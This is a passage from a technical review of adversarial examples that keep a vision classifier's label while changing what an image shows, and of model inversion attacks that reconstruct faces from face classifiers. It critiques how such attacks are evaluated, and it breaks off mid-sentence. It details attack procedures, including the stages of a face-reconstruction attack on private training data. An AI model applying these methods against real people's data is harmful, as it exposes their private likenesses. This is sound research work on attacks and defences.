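Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between the clean and Type I images. But at the lowest threshold, the gap of 7.2 percentage points is more than chance would usually produce with 500 images, so there is probably a small effect, though it is far too small to build a detector on.

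For FaceNet, the detector with the stronger of two smoothing filters flagged 97.1% of Type II examples, 6.4% of clean photographs and 3.2% of Type I examples. The Type I faces may have been flagged less often than real photographs because autoencoders tend to produce soft images, which smoothing changes less.

These results are the best evidence for the missing-features explanation. If the network had classified the new 5 as a 4 because of a faint trace of noise, squeezing would have removed the trace and changed the answer. Squeezing mostly left the answer unchanged, so the answer must depend on something coarser. That could still be a visible remnant of the 4 in the shape of the strokes, which would make the image ambiguous and the mistake less strange.

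Tang and colleagues got a less clear result when they retrained FaceNet on adversarial examples from one attack at a time and measured its accuracy on held-out examples. FGSM and PGD are two standard Type II attacks.

| FaceNet retrained on | Accuracy on Type I | Accuracy on FGSM | Accuracy on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I examples | 55.4% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| FGSM examples | 11.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
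| PGD examples | 14.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Training on Type II examples clearly did little against Type I examples. Tang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training helps against the other type, but the network retrained on Type I examples handled nearly all the Type II examples. This is probably because the researchers made every test example against the original FaceNet. Any retraining changes the weights, which may be enough to stop finely tuned noise from working. The table doesn't include a network retrained only on ordinary photographs or any new attacks on the retrained networks, so we can't tell much from it about how robust those networks became.

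### Larger networks and human judges

Tang and colleagues' digit classifiers were tiny, which left open whether large networks for photographs have the same gaps. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they calculated the direction in which the network's confidence in "goose" changes fastest, removed that component from the step, and added a small correction to keep the confidence high. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so it can change in that many independent directions, and for a very small step only one of them affects the confidence. The final image looks like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still labels it "goose" with very high confidence. The method worked for all pairs among five photographs, on both an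 ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

This extends the sphere example to a large network, where the invisible directions change from point to point. But it is weaker evidence for missing features, because the final image is almost identical to the real photograph of the terrier. That makes it an ordinary Type II example as well, like the noisy 8 that a classifier reads as a 3. Tang and colleagues' decoder allows much less of this noise.

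Other researchers destroyed the image while keeping the classifier's label correct. Ali Borji introduced the idea in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2022), and *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ImageNet networks. The 2025 attack uses gradient ascent to raise the probability of the correct label until the image is far from the original. With the largest changes tested, the best variant of the attack still kept the label on about 91% of images.

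A follow-up with the same main title, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), tested such images on people. Five participants saw small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has ten classes. They named 85% of the unmodified photographs correctly but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, and chose "cannot tell" for 83% of those. The attacked network labelled all of the most heavily altered images correctly. The pilot is very small, with 12 answers at the strongest setting, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. Another detector, which measured how unusual the network's internal features were, flagged all of them at first, but none once Borji added that measure to the attack's objective. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success either.

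### Whether the images fool other networks

For most of these attacks, the false positives are largely specific to the network under attack. Nie and colleagues found that other ImageNet networks kept the original label on fewer than 5% of the heavily altered images. In Borji's experiments, a second network also correctly labelled 97% of the handwritten digits, but only 36% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet photographs. The digits are an exception because other networks could still recognise them, and people probably could too.

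In *Type-I Generative Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found that images made with the autoencoder method transferred poorly to a network with a different design. Of the images made against a ResNet-50, 73.2% kept their original label on that network and 55.3% did on the deeper ResNet-101, but only 6.5% did on InceptionV3. The team then trained a generator to produce Type I examples directly. When they trained it to preserve the attacked network's label, its images transferred about as badly, with 3.2% keeping their label on InceptionV3. When they trained it to preserve the network's internal features instead, between 69% and 71% kept their label on each of the other four networks.

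This rate of transfer would be alarming only if the images really showed something else, which He and colleagues did not check with human judges. They counted an attack as successful whenever a network gave the new image the original label. The ResNet-50 labelled 76.0% of the unmodified photographs correctly, so returning every photograph unchanged would have scored 76.0%, slightly more than the 75.2% their method scored on that network. The features they preserved also come partly from early stages of the network, and Feather and colleagues found that people can usually recognise images that match a photograph at early stages. Some of the transfer may therefore come from images in which the original object is still visible, and a score that depends only on classifiers cannot separate those from real Type I examples.

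## Small changes that alter what an image shows but not the prediction of a robust model

Tang and colleagues' attack could redraw an entire digit or face, but a much smaller change can also alter what an image shows. The standard defences against Type II examples train a classifier to disregard small changes, so they can create Type I errors. The usual robustness score counts these errors as correct predictions because it is based on the assumption that a small change never alters what an image shows.

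Much of the research on this problem calls Type I examples "invariance-based" and Type II examples "sensitivity-based" or "perturbation-based".

### An invertible network and the numbers it ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier in which it is easy to inspect the information that doesn't affect the prediction. The network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and is invertible, so running it backwards recovers the image. The first numbers in the list, one per class, are the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. The other numbers don't affect the prediction. The network was about as accurate as the standard ResNet-18; its top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18.

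Let F be the network, z_s the logits and z_n the ignored numbers. To make a Type I example, the researchers took the logits of image A and the ignored numbers of image B, then ran the network backwards:

x′ = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

The network gives x′ the same class probabilities as it gives A because their logits are the same, but x′ looks like B. The researchers could combine almost any content with any set of logits, for both digits and photographs. They also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, using gradient descent to match the logits of a chosen photograph, and found the same failure.

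They blame cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(y; x), which measures how much an image x reveals about its label y. An invertible network loses no information, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers add to what the logits already provide. Cross-entropy training raises the first term. Once the logits determine the label, the last term is zero and the first cannot rise further, even if the label could also be determined from the ignored numbers alone.

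A separate classifier that used only the ignored numbers misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits. The two parts of the list agree in real images, but swapping makes them disagree, and what a person sees depends on the part that the original classifier ignores.

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that prediction fail. Swapping then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. A classifier using only the ignored numbers still got 72.3% of test digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing, so their conclusion that they had removed most of the label information from those numbers seems too strong. The new training objective helped in a test where a single pixel at the edge of each training image gave away the label. When they removed that pixel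 from the test images, the invertible network's error was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new objective.

### A guarantee that must be wrong somewhere

Swapped images can differ from the original by any amount, whereas researchers studying defences usually limit the difference. They often measure it as the largest change to any single pixel, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier is robust on an image within distance ε if no change of up to ε per pixel alters its correct prediction. For some classifiers, researchers can prove this robustness mathematically.

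Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a simple case of a robust classifier that is wrong. It rounds every pixel to black or white before it classifies a digit. Suppose that an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by fading the vertical stroke and adding the missing strokes in grey:

| Part of the image | Original 1 | Altered image | After rounding |
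|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stroke | 1.0 | 0.6 | White |
| Added strokes | 0 | 0.4 | Black |
| Background | 0 | 0 | Black |

A person sees a grey 4 on a black background, but rounding removes the added strokes and restores the faded stroke, so the classifier receives the original 1.

No pixel in the altered image differs from the original 1 by more than 0.4, so a guarantee that the prediction stays the same within that distance also covers the altered image. The guarantee holds because the classifier still predicts "1", but that prediction is now wrong. Every classifier with this guarantee must make the same mistake, so better training cannot fix it.

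Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a 1 and a 4 differ by nearly 1 at some pixel. The regions within 0.4 of each image therefore don't overlap, and a classifier can predict 1 throughout one region and 4 throughout the other.

### Redrawing digits within the limit

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) tests whether published robust models keep their prediction when a small change alters the class an image shows. In the paper, an image counts as an invariance-based example only if it lies within ε of the original and shows a different, recognisable class. Without the distance limit, any 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 would qualify.

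Their automated method started from 100 random test digits. For each one, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of another class and picked the result closest to the test digit. It then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that result by at most ε. A variant limited the number of changed pixels instead. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to pick out combinations that looked like the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers produced the hand-made examples by redrawing 50 test digits in an image editor that enforced the limit.

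Forty people then labelled the images, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit | Automated | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| Few changed pixels | 55% | not reported |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The automated figures may be slightly too high. For the images with few changed pixels, Tramèr and colleagues report agreement on a new label for 55, agreement on the old label for 34 and no consensus for 18, a total of 107. The text of the 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, a total of 100, so the 55 probably includes images for which the new label was only the most common answer.

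One model is mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct prediction within distance 0.4 on 87% of MNIST test digits. On the 100 automated examples at that distance, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which would count as excellent in a robustness test. Its predictions matched the human labels on only 60% of those examples according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to the detailed results. On the hand-made examples, they matched 12% of the time.

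These percentages mostly measure how well each method redrew the digits. A model that never changed its prediction would agree with people on every example whose label had not changed, which was 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The hand-made figure is more informative because the automated method often failed to produce a new digit.

The errors follow from the guarantee. If the 50 hand-made examples are representative, a person can redraw about 88% of test digits within the limit, and the guarantee covers 87% of them. At least 75% of all test digits must then be in both groups, and the model is certain to misclassify the redrawn version of each.

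Other defended models, which have no such proof, also did badly. ABS learns a separate generative model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same with pixels rounded to black or white. At a limit of 0.3, the results were:

| Model | Keeps the original label under a Type II attack | Agrees with people on the 21 successfully redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
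| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% |

The comparison with the undefended model is fragile. It rests on 21 images, and in the 2019 version the undefended baseline also agreed with people on none of its redrawn digits at this limit. On the images with few changed pixels, the baseline's agreement was 54% in the 2019 version and 80% in the 2020 version, while the figures for the five defended models stayed the same. Two of the five had slightly higher agreement than the 2019 baseline.

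Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by training the same network design with limits from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with higher limits agreed with people less often on the redrawn digits. The training also made Type I errors more likely at distances beyond its limit, where it no longer made the model robust. For example, a model trained at 0.2 kept the original label under only 6% of Type II attacks at 0.3, but it was still more prone to Type I errors at that distance than an undefended model.

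### The formal trade-off

Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that shows a different class. If a model is robust to all changes to x up to some distance greater than ε*(x), it predicts the same class for that nearest image as for x, which is a Type I error.

A smaller limit avoids this but leaves other images unprotected. Shifting a 3 sideways by a few pixels turns some pixels from black to white, a distance of 1, although the image still shows a 3. The grey 4 is only 0.4 away from the original 1, so any limit that excludes the grey 4 also excludes the shifted 3. The model may then still misclassify the shifted 3, which is a Type II error.

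Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly. Someone who had one could label a new image correctly by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the closest. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could set the distance to 0 between images of the same class and 1 between all others.

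The argument assumes that the oracle gives definite labels and that the defence enforces a constant prediction within a fixed distance. Under these assumptions, a large limit guarantees Type I errors, while a small limit may leave Type II errors. The trade-off applies only to this way of training, since a perfect classifier would make neither error. Setting a different limit for each image would help in principle, but this requires knowing ε*(x), which depends on human judgement.

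Tramèr and colleagues use a toy model to explain why overly robust classifiers still do well on ordinary test images. In a simplified version, feature x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5 and alone determines the true class. Feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but nearly always matches it in a cleaned dataset. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, so robust training favours x₂. The resulting classifier has almost perfect robust accuracy, but an attacker can change the true class of any input without changing the classifier's prediction.

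In Tang and colleagues' terms, x₁ has become a missing feature, because robust training penalises the classifier for using it. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play the role of x₂. It is fairly predictive of an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

### Training against both errors

The toy model suggests that varying the irrelevant features during training could keep the classifier from relying on them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting digits before perturbing them. The resulting models matched human labels more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended model.

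Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained directly on redrawn digits. They generated 500 with the automated method and asked ten people to label them. The labels supplied by the method turned out to be unreliable, and retraining an undefended network on them reduced its accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, the researchers compared three ways of training the same network:

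| Training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on Type II examples | Agreement with people on redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Type II examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both Type II examples and redrawn digits did not match the best result on either. Adding the redrawn digits only after training on Type II examples worked less well, with 52.1% robustness on Type II examples and 67.0% on redrawn digits. Each robustness figure comes from only 100 images. The redrawn test digits were also the same for every model, so an attacker who targeted the combined model might fool it more often.

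*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a small CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog that looks partly like a deer after changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, about 6% of the brightness scale. Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to keep classifying this image as a frog. Doubling the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced one standard method's accuracy on unmodified photographs from 81.1% to 64.9%.

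Their alternative trains the network on two kinds of altered image. When the attack penalises visible differences, the network must keep its prediction. When the attack has no such penalty, the training target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the original and for a more strongly altered version, so the network's own prediction substitutes for human judgement. Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods at both limits, but their tests measure Type II errors, not how many Type I errors the method prevents.

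### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness. A perturbation limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) that is common for photographs. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even this limit can be too large. Their best model withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.7% of 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that it misclassified. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. Some had become ambiguous, but in 39% of the 727, the model and most human raters chose the same wrong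 class.

The benchmark penalises the model for giving the same label as people on those roughly 280 images. A model that kept the original label would score higher, even though it would be making a Type I error. If people correctly labelled all the altered images that had not fooled the model, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, so a score far above that would be suspicious. This estimate depends on three raters from the research team. They also mislabelled some of the unmodified photographs, although their accuracy on those was about 25 percentage points higher.

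The robustness of the attacked model probably affects whether a small change alters what people see in an image. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes to photographs can strongly alter which category people see if a robust network guides the changes, but not if an ordinary one does. An attack on a weak classifier can succeed with noise that means nothing to people, but an attack on a more robust one has to change features that people use too. A limit on the size of the change that keeps what people see the same in attacks on the weak classifier may therefore not do so in attacks on the robust one.

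Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes large photograph classifiers more prone to Type I errors in general. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence in the original class across blends of a photograph and two altered images that looked like other classes. Average confidence was 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one, which suggests that training enlarged the region where the prediction stays the same. For a vision transformer, adversarial training lowered average confidence from 0.68 to 0.59. For both designs, the altered images made against the adversarially trained version resembled the other class less closely, and those for the transformer contained visible traces of the original photograph.

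Feather and colleagues found that people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily, which also suggests a benefit of adversarial training. The training can bring a network's internal features closer to human perception and still force its final label to stay constant over too large a region around each training image. Reconstructions from inversion attacks may lie outside all of those regions, so this trade-off alone does not determine whether a robust evaluator would accept more or fewer false reconstructions.

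## Inverting a face classifier with and without an image generator

In the first inversion attacks on face classifiers, people judged whether a reconstruction showed the right person. Zhang and colleagues replaced the human judges with an evaluation model, partly to score more images and partly to reject the meaningless patterns that earlier attacks produced on deep networks. The model rejected those patterns, but they looked nothing like the realistic faces that later attacks produce.

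### Faces that people could pick out of a line-up

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked three small classifiers trained to recognise 40 people from seven black-and-white photographs of each. The basic attack starts from a black image and changes its pixels for up to 5,000 steps to raise the probability of the chosen person. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar gradient ascent to make fooling images.

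Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each reconstruction with five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. The simplest classifier, softmax regression, gave the best reconstructions. Workers answered 75% of its tasks correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing, and when the right person was among the photographs, they picked that person up to 87% of the time. The two networks with hidden layers gave faint or blurry faces, and workers did worse on those, though still at least twice as well as guessing. Both networks classified faces more accurately, with error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, compared with 7.5% for softmax regression.

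Softmax regression scores each person with a weighted sum of the pixels, and training builds those weights by adding and subtracting the training photographs. Raising the score for person 12 therefore adds something like a blend of that person's photographs to the black image. Hidden layers make the link between weights and photographs much less direct, which probably explains why networks with hidden layers produce poorer reconstructions.

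The line-up was a fairly easy test because Fredrikson and colleagues drew the other faces at random, so a beard or glasses could be enough to identify the right one. But the attack could not optimise its images against the workers, and a pattern that only the classifier recognised as person 12 would not have helped them choose.

### Deeper networks and unrecognisable reconstructions

The same attack failed on a convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) inverted all ten classes and got no recognisable object. They blamed the variety within each class. In their view, inversion produces an average of a class's features, which people can recognise only if all the class's training images show the same thing, as when each class is one person.

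Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) gave a different explanation in *Deep Models Under the GAN*. They warned that inversion can end up in "an unrepresented part of the input space", where images look nothing like the class, and that an attacker might mistake the result for private information. They cited a similar procedure in which Goodfellow and colleagues optimised an image until a network labelled it "airplane", though it looked random.

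The two explanations predict different results for deep face classifiers. If variety within a class is the problem, inverting one should still produce a recognisable person. If the class region extends far beyond the training data, the attack should fail on faces too, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Hitaj and colleagues suggested a generative adversarial network (GAN) as a remedy. A GAN trains two networks together. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Hitaj and colleagues used their GAN in a different kind of attack, in which one of several parties training a shared model extracts another party's data during training, so their results do not apply directly to a finished classifier.

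Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm (2019), in *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks*, used a GAN to invert trained classifiers, including one trained on six of the ten handwritten digits. Searching over pixels produced noise that the classifier labeled as digits with high confidence, while searching over the GAN's latent vectors produced readable digits. But the GAN had been trained on images of all ten digits, including the six that the attack was trying to recover. The attack could reveal which known symbols the classifier had learned, but it did not show that an attacker can reconstruct an unknown one. Basu and colleagues also judged the results only by eye.

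How far a classifier and people can disagree about the same reconstructions is clear from *GAMIN* (2019), which describes an attack on digit classifiers that only needs their outputs. The attack trains a stand-in for the target model and, at the same time, a generator whose images the stand-in should assign to a chosen digit. This generator does not learn from real digits. Thirteen volunteers then named the digit they saw or answered that they could not decide:

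| Target model, from simplest to most complex | Accepted by the stand-in | Recognised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 98% | 55% |
| Smaller fully connected network | 100% | 49% |
| Larger fully connected network | 100% | 28% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 74% | 27% |
| Larger convolutional network | 100% | 21% |

The stand-in classifier accepted every image in the last row, although people recognised only about a fifth of them. A classifier used in the optimisation therefore cannot also be used to evaluate the results.

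### How the generator-based attack works

Zhang and colleagues divided CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, into two groups of people. They trained the target models to recognise 1,000 people from 30,000 private photographs, and trained the generator on public photographs of the others. The generator's training data therefore included no one whom the attack later tried to reconstruct, which avoids the problem in Basu and colleagues' digit experiment.

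The attack first trains a GAN on the public faces. The generator's training also rewards diversity, as the target model measures it. If F(G(w)) stands for the features that the target model computes from the generated face G(w), the diversity term is the average, over random pairs of latent vectors, of

‖F(G(w₁)) − F(G(w₂))‖ / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

If every latent vector produced nearly the same features in the target model, the model's output could not guide the search. The term therefore pushes the generator to make faces that the target model can tell apart.

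The attack then keeps the generator fixed and looks for the latent vector that minimises

−D(G(w)) − 100 · log C_y(G(w))

Here D is the discriminator's score for how realistic the face looks, and C_y is the target model's probability for the chosen person. The first term is the prior loss (or realism loss), and the second is the identity loss multiplied by a weight of 100. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% lowers the weighted identity loss by 230, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers it by 9.5. The discriminator's score has no fixed scale, so the weight alone does not show which term dominates.

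The search starts from five random latent vectors, takes 1,500 steps from each, and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss as the reconstruction. The target model therefore both guides the search and determines which of the five faces is kept.

### What the evaluation model rejected

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran Fredrikson and colleagues' pixel-level attack on three deep face classifiers (VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe). The reconstructions were meaningless patterns, but the target models classified all of them as the intended person. Zhang and colleagues compared these patterns to adversarial examples, and the patterns are Type I examples in the broad sense.

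The protocol requires a network other than the target model to score the reconstructions, because the pixel-level attack would have scored perfectly on the target model.

A second baseline, inpainting, used only public data. Given part of a photograph, it fills in the rest, and given nothing, it simply produces a realistic face. The attack accuracies without any part of a private photograph were:

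| Method | Optimised against the target model | Realistic faces | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting from public data | No | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel-level attack | Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generator-based attack | Yes | Yes | 28% | 44% | 46% |

The first row shows that the evaluation model does not label just any realistic face as the chosen person. With 1,000 people to choose from, a random face should be classified as that person about 0.1% of the time. The second row shows that fooling images made against one network did not fool the other.

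Neither baseline is both realistic and optimised, so neither gives a false-positive rate for the images in the last row. The table therefore doesn't determine the true success rate for ResNet-152, where attack accuracy is 44%. Assuming the evaluation model accepts 96% of true reconstructions, the same as its accuracy on real photographs, the true success rate is 46% if the model accepts no false reconstructions, but only 21% if it accepts 30% of them.

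There is also reason to expect more false positives in the last row than in the second. A second network tends to reject patterns that exploit the first network's quirks, as it does with most metamers, but the generator already makes such patterns hard to produce. The search is left with features of real faces. Two networks trained on the same people may well respond to these features in the same way, even when the face belongs to the wrong person. The generator and the evaluation model may therefore both block the same noise, while neither reliably blocks a realistic face of somebody else. Ho and colleagues later measured how often the evaluation model accepts such faces.

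The evaluation model's score is probably also higher because the original attack keeps, from five restarts, only the face to which the target model gives the highest probability. Chen and colleagues re-ran the generator-based attack on the same three network designs but averaged the accuracy over all five restarts. They got 21%, 32% and 31%, compared with the original 28%, 44% and 46%, though other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed. The chosen faces may score higher because they are better likenesses or because they are more convincing false positives.

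The evaluation model was also less independent of the target models than one would expect from the protocol. It had learned to recognize the same people, and it was based on the same face recognition network as one of them, face.evoLVe. The shared design probably mattered little in this experiment, since the attack on ResNet-152 scored almost as high as the attack on face.evoLVe.

### A theorem about leakage, and what a search finds

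Zhang and colleagues also had a theoretical argument that accurate classifiers leak private information. In the simplest case, where the attacker has no part of the photograph, they define a model's predictive power for person y as the average, over real images x of that person, of

log p_f(y | x) − log p_f(y)

Here p_f(y | x) is the probability that model f gives to y for the image x, and p_f(y) is its average probability for y over faces in general. An ideal attacker can combine the model with knowledge of how common each face is, p(x), using Bayes' rule:

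p_f(x | y) = p_f(y | x) · p(x) / p_f(y)

The result is a distribution over possible images of person y. The theorem states that a model with at least as much predictive power as another gives a distribution at least as close to the true one. The proof substitutes Bayes' rule into the standard measure of distance between distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which leaves only the difference in predictive power.

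But the ideal attacker recovers a whole distribution, while the actual attack looks for a single image with a high score. Suppose one face in 1,000 belongs to person y and gets a 99% probability of being y, while one in a million belongs to somebody else but gets 99.9%. An attacker who sampled from the distribution above would draw a wrong face about once in 1,000 tries, but one who found the face with the highest probability would get a wrong one every time. Such rare false positives hardly reduce the model's predictive power, so the theorem does not rule them out. The actual attack also has a realism term, but it does not help if the wrong face is realistic.

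In experiments, the attack generally scored higher against models with more predictive power. This fits the theorem, but transfer could produce the same result. A more accurate target model probably shares more features with an accurate evaluation model, so its false positives should carry over to the evaluation model more often.

### Signs of real leakage and of mistaken acceptance

A classifier with a different task gives better evidence of real leakage. Zhang and colleagues used one to check whether reconstructions had the right gender, hair colour and other attributes. The generator-based attack got the gender right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for faces made from public data alone. The search had not optimised for gender, so the attack had probably recovered something true about the people it targeted. But a reconstruction can have the right gender without resembling the person,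 and the 26% with the wrong gender can hardly be good likenesses.

Other results suggest that the evaluation model can identify the right person without their identifying features. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues covered private photographs with a T-shaped mask designed to hide all such features, then filled the gap by inpainting from public data. The evaluation model still assigned 20% of the images to the right person. Since the inpainting network had no information about the person's appearance under the mask, the evaluation model must have relied on something outside it, such as the hair or the outline of the face, or recognised the particular photograph if it was in the training data. A reconstruction that got only such details right might also be assigned to the right person.

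With access to the target model, accuracy on the masked photographs rose to between 58% and 64%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap between these figures and those for inpainting as proof that the attack "truly reveals private information". The gap shows that access to the target model changes the result, but optimising the hidden region could raise the evaluation model's confidence without restoring the person's real features.

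The evaluation model was also a less effective filter for handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 40% for pixel-level inversion, well above chance, and 80% for the generator-based attack. They did not test whether people could read the pixel-level digits, so the 40% could include real successes, false ones or both. On chest X-rays, pixel-level inversion scored 14%, the same as guessing among the seven private classes.

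### Distances that depend on the same network

Zhang and colleagues introduced three measures alongside attack accuracy. Peak signal-to-noise ratio compares a reconstruction with a real photograph pixel by pixel. It does not depend on a classifier, but it gives a low score to a good likeness if the face is shifted or rotated.

The other two measures compare features from the second-to-last layer of the evaluation model. Feature distance is the distance from a reconstruction's features to the average features of the chosen person's photographs, and nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest of those photographs.

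These distances can agree with attack accuracy without confirming it. The evaluation model's last layer computes its answer directly from the same features, so a wrong face that it accepts must have features which favour the chosen person. Such a face will often be close to that person's photographs by these measures too. For VGG16, the results were:

| Method | Feature distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
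|---|---|---|
| Inpainting from public data | 2,425 | 2,369 |
| Pixel-level attack | 2,256 | 2,398 |
| Generator-based attack | 2,012 | 2,099 |

The meaningless patterns are closer to the chosen person than the realistic faces are in feature distance, but the realistic faces are slightly closer in nearest-neighbour distance. The comparison includes no real photographs, so it does not show how small either distance should be for a good likeness.

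Chen and colleagues added FID, a measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones in quality and variety. They calculated it only for reconstructions that the evaluation model accepted, so that model's mistakes also affect which images count towards the FID.

*Trap-MID* (2024), which proposes a defence against inversion, still scored attacks this way, using the same kind of evaluation model, a face.evoLVe network with 95.88% accuracy. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that attack accuracy depends largely on how similar the evaluation and target models are in design and training. It recommends the distances as more objective, but this is doubtful for the nearest-neighbour distance, which is normally computed with the evaluation model.

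*DiffMI* (2025) still defends scoring with networks that the attack did not use, partly because an attacker may want to impersonate someone across several face recognition systems. The score suits that purpose because an image that gets past other systems does harm even if it doesn't look like the person. But a reconstruction is supposed to show what the person looks like, and an image can be useful for impersonation without doing that.

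## Keeping fooling images out of a reconstruction attack

A generator keeps the result of an inversion attack looking like a face, but not necessarily the target's face. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2022) shows three generated portraits that a classifier assigned to the same person with probability close to 100%. The portraits look very different from each other, and none has the person's characteristic features. An attacker who has never seen the person can hardly tell such failures from good likenesses.

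The Plug and Play Attack includes several steps meant to exclude fooling images from its reconstructions. According to Smith and colleagues, it has since become the main attack for testing defences at high resolution.

### The steps of the attack

Some earlier attacks trained a separate generator for every target model. The Plug and Play Attack uses a ready-made one, StyleGAN2, which had learned from 70,000 photographs on the website Flickr. StyleGAN2 turns a random latent vector into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, and then turns that into a face. The attack searches over the intermediate vector. Against a target model trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, it goes through three stages for each person:

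1. Generate 2,000 random faces, run each one and its mirror image through the target model, and keep the 200 with the highest average probability for the person.
2. Adjust the vectors of these 200 faces in 50 steps. At each step, cut out the centre of the generated image, shrink it, take a random crop covering 90% to 100% of what is left, and change the vector to lower the loss on that crop.
3. Take 100 random crops of each finished face, covering 50% to 90% of the image, and average the target model's probability over them. Keep the 50 faces with the highest average.

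The loss has no realism term. Struppek and colleagues left out the discriminator because it would pull the faces towards the style of the Flickr photographs and away from the style of the private ones. How realistic the faces look therefore depends entirely on the generator.

The random crops are the main precaution against fooling images. If an image fools the target model only through an exact arrangement of pixels, cropping and rescaling should destroy the effect. The average probability for the three misleading portraits did fall to nearly zero under random crops. But those were easy cases, because the researchers had produced them with weakened versions of the attack and picked them by hand. A face from the full attack has already been through 50 steps of mild cropping and may have become robust to it, so the final stage uses smaller crops.

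### Replacing the cross-entropy loss

Earlier attacks minimised the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the target model's probability for the chosen person. The derivative of this loss with respect to the person's logit (the score before softmax) is p − 1, which is −0.5 at a probability of 50% and only −0.01 at 99%. Struppek and colleagues argue that the search therefore stalls early. A randomly chosen starting face can reach a high probability after a few small changes and then change little, even if its features are wrong.

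The Plug and Play Attack uses the Poincaré loss instead, a distance from hyperbolic geometry:

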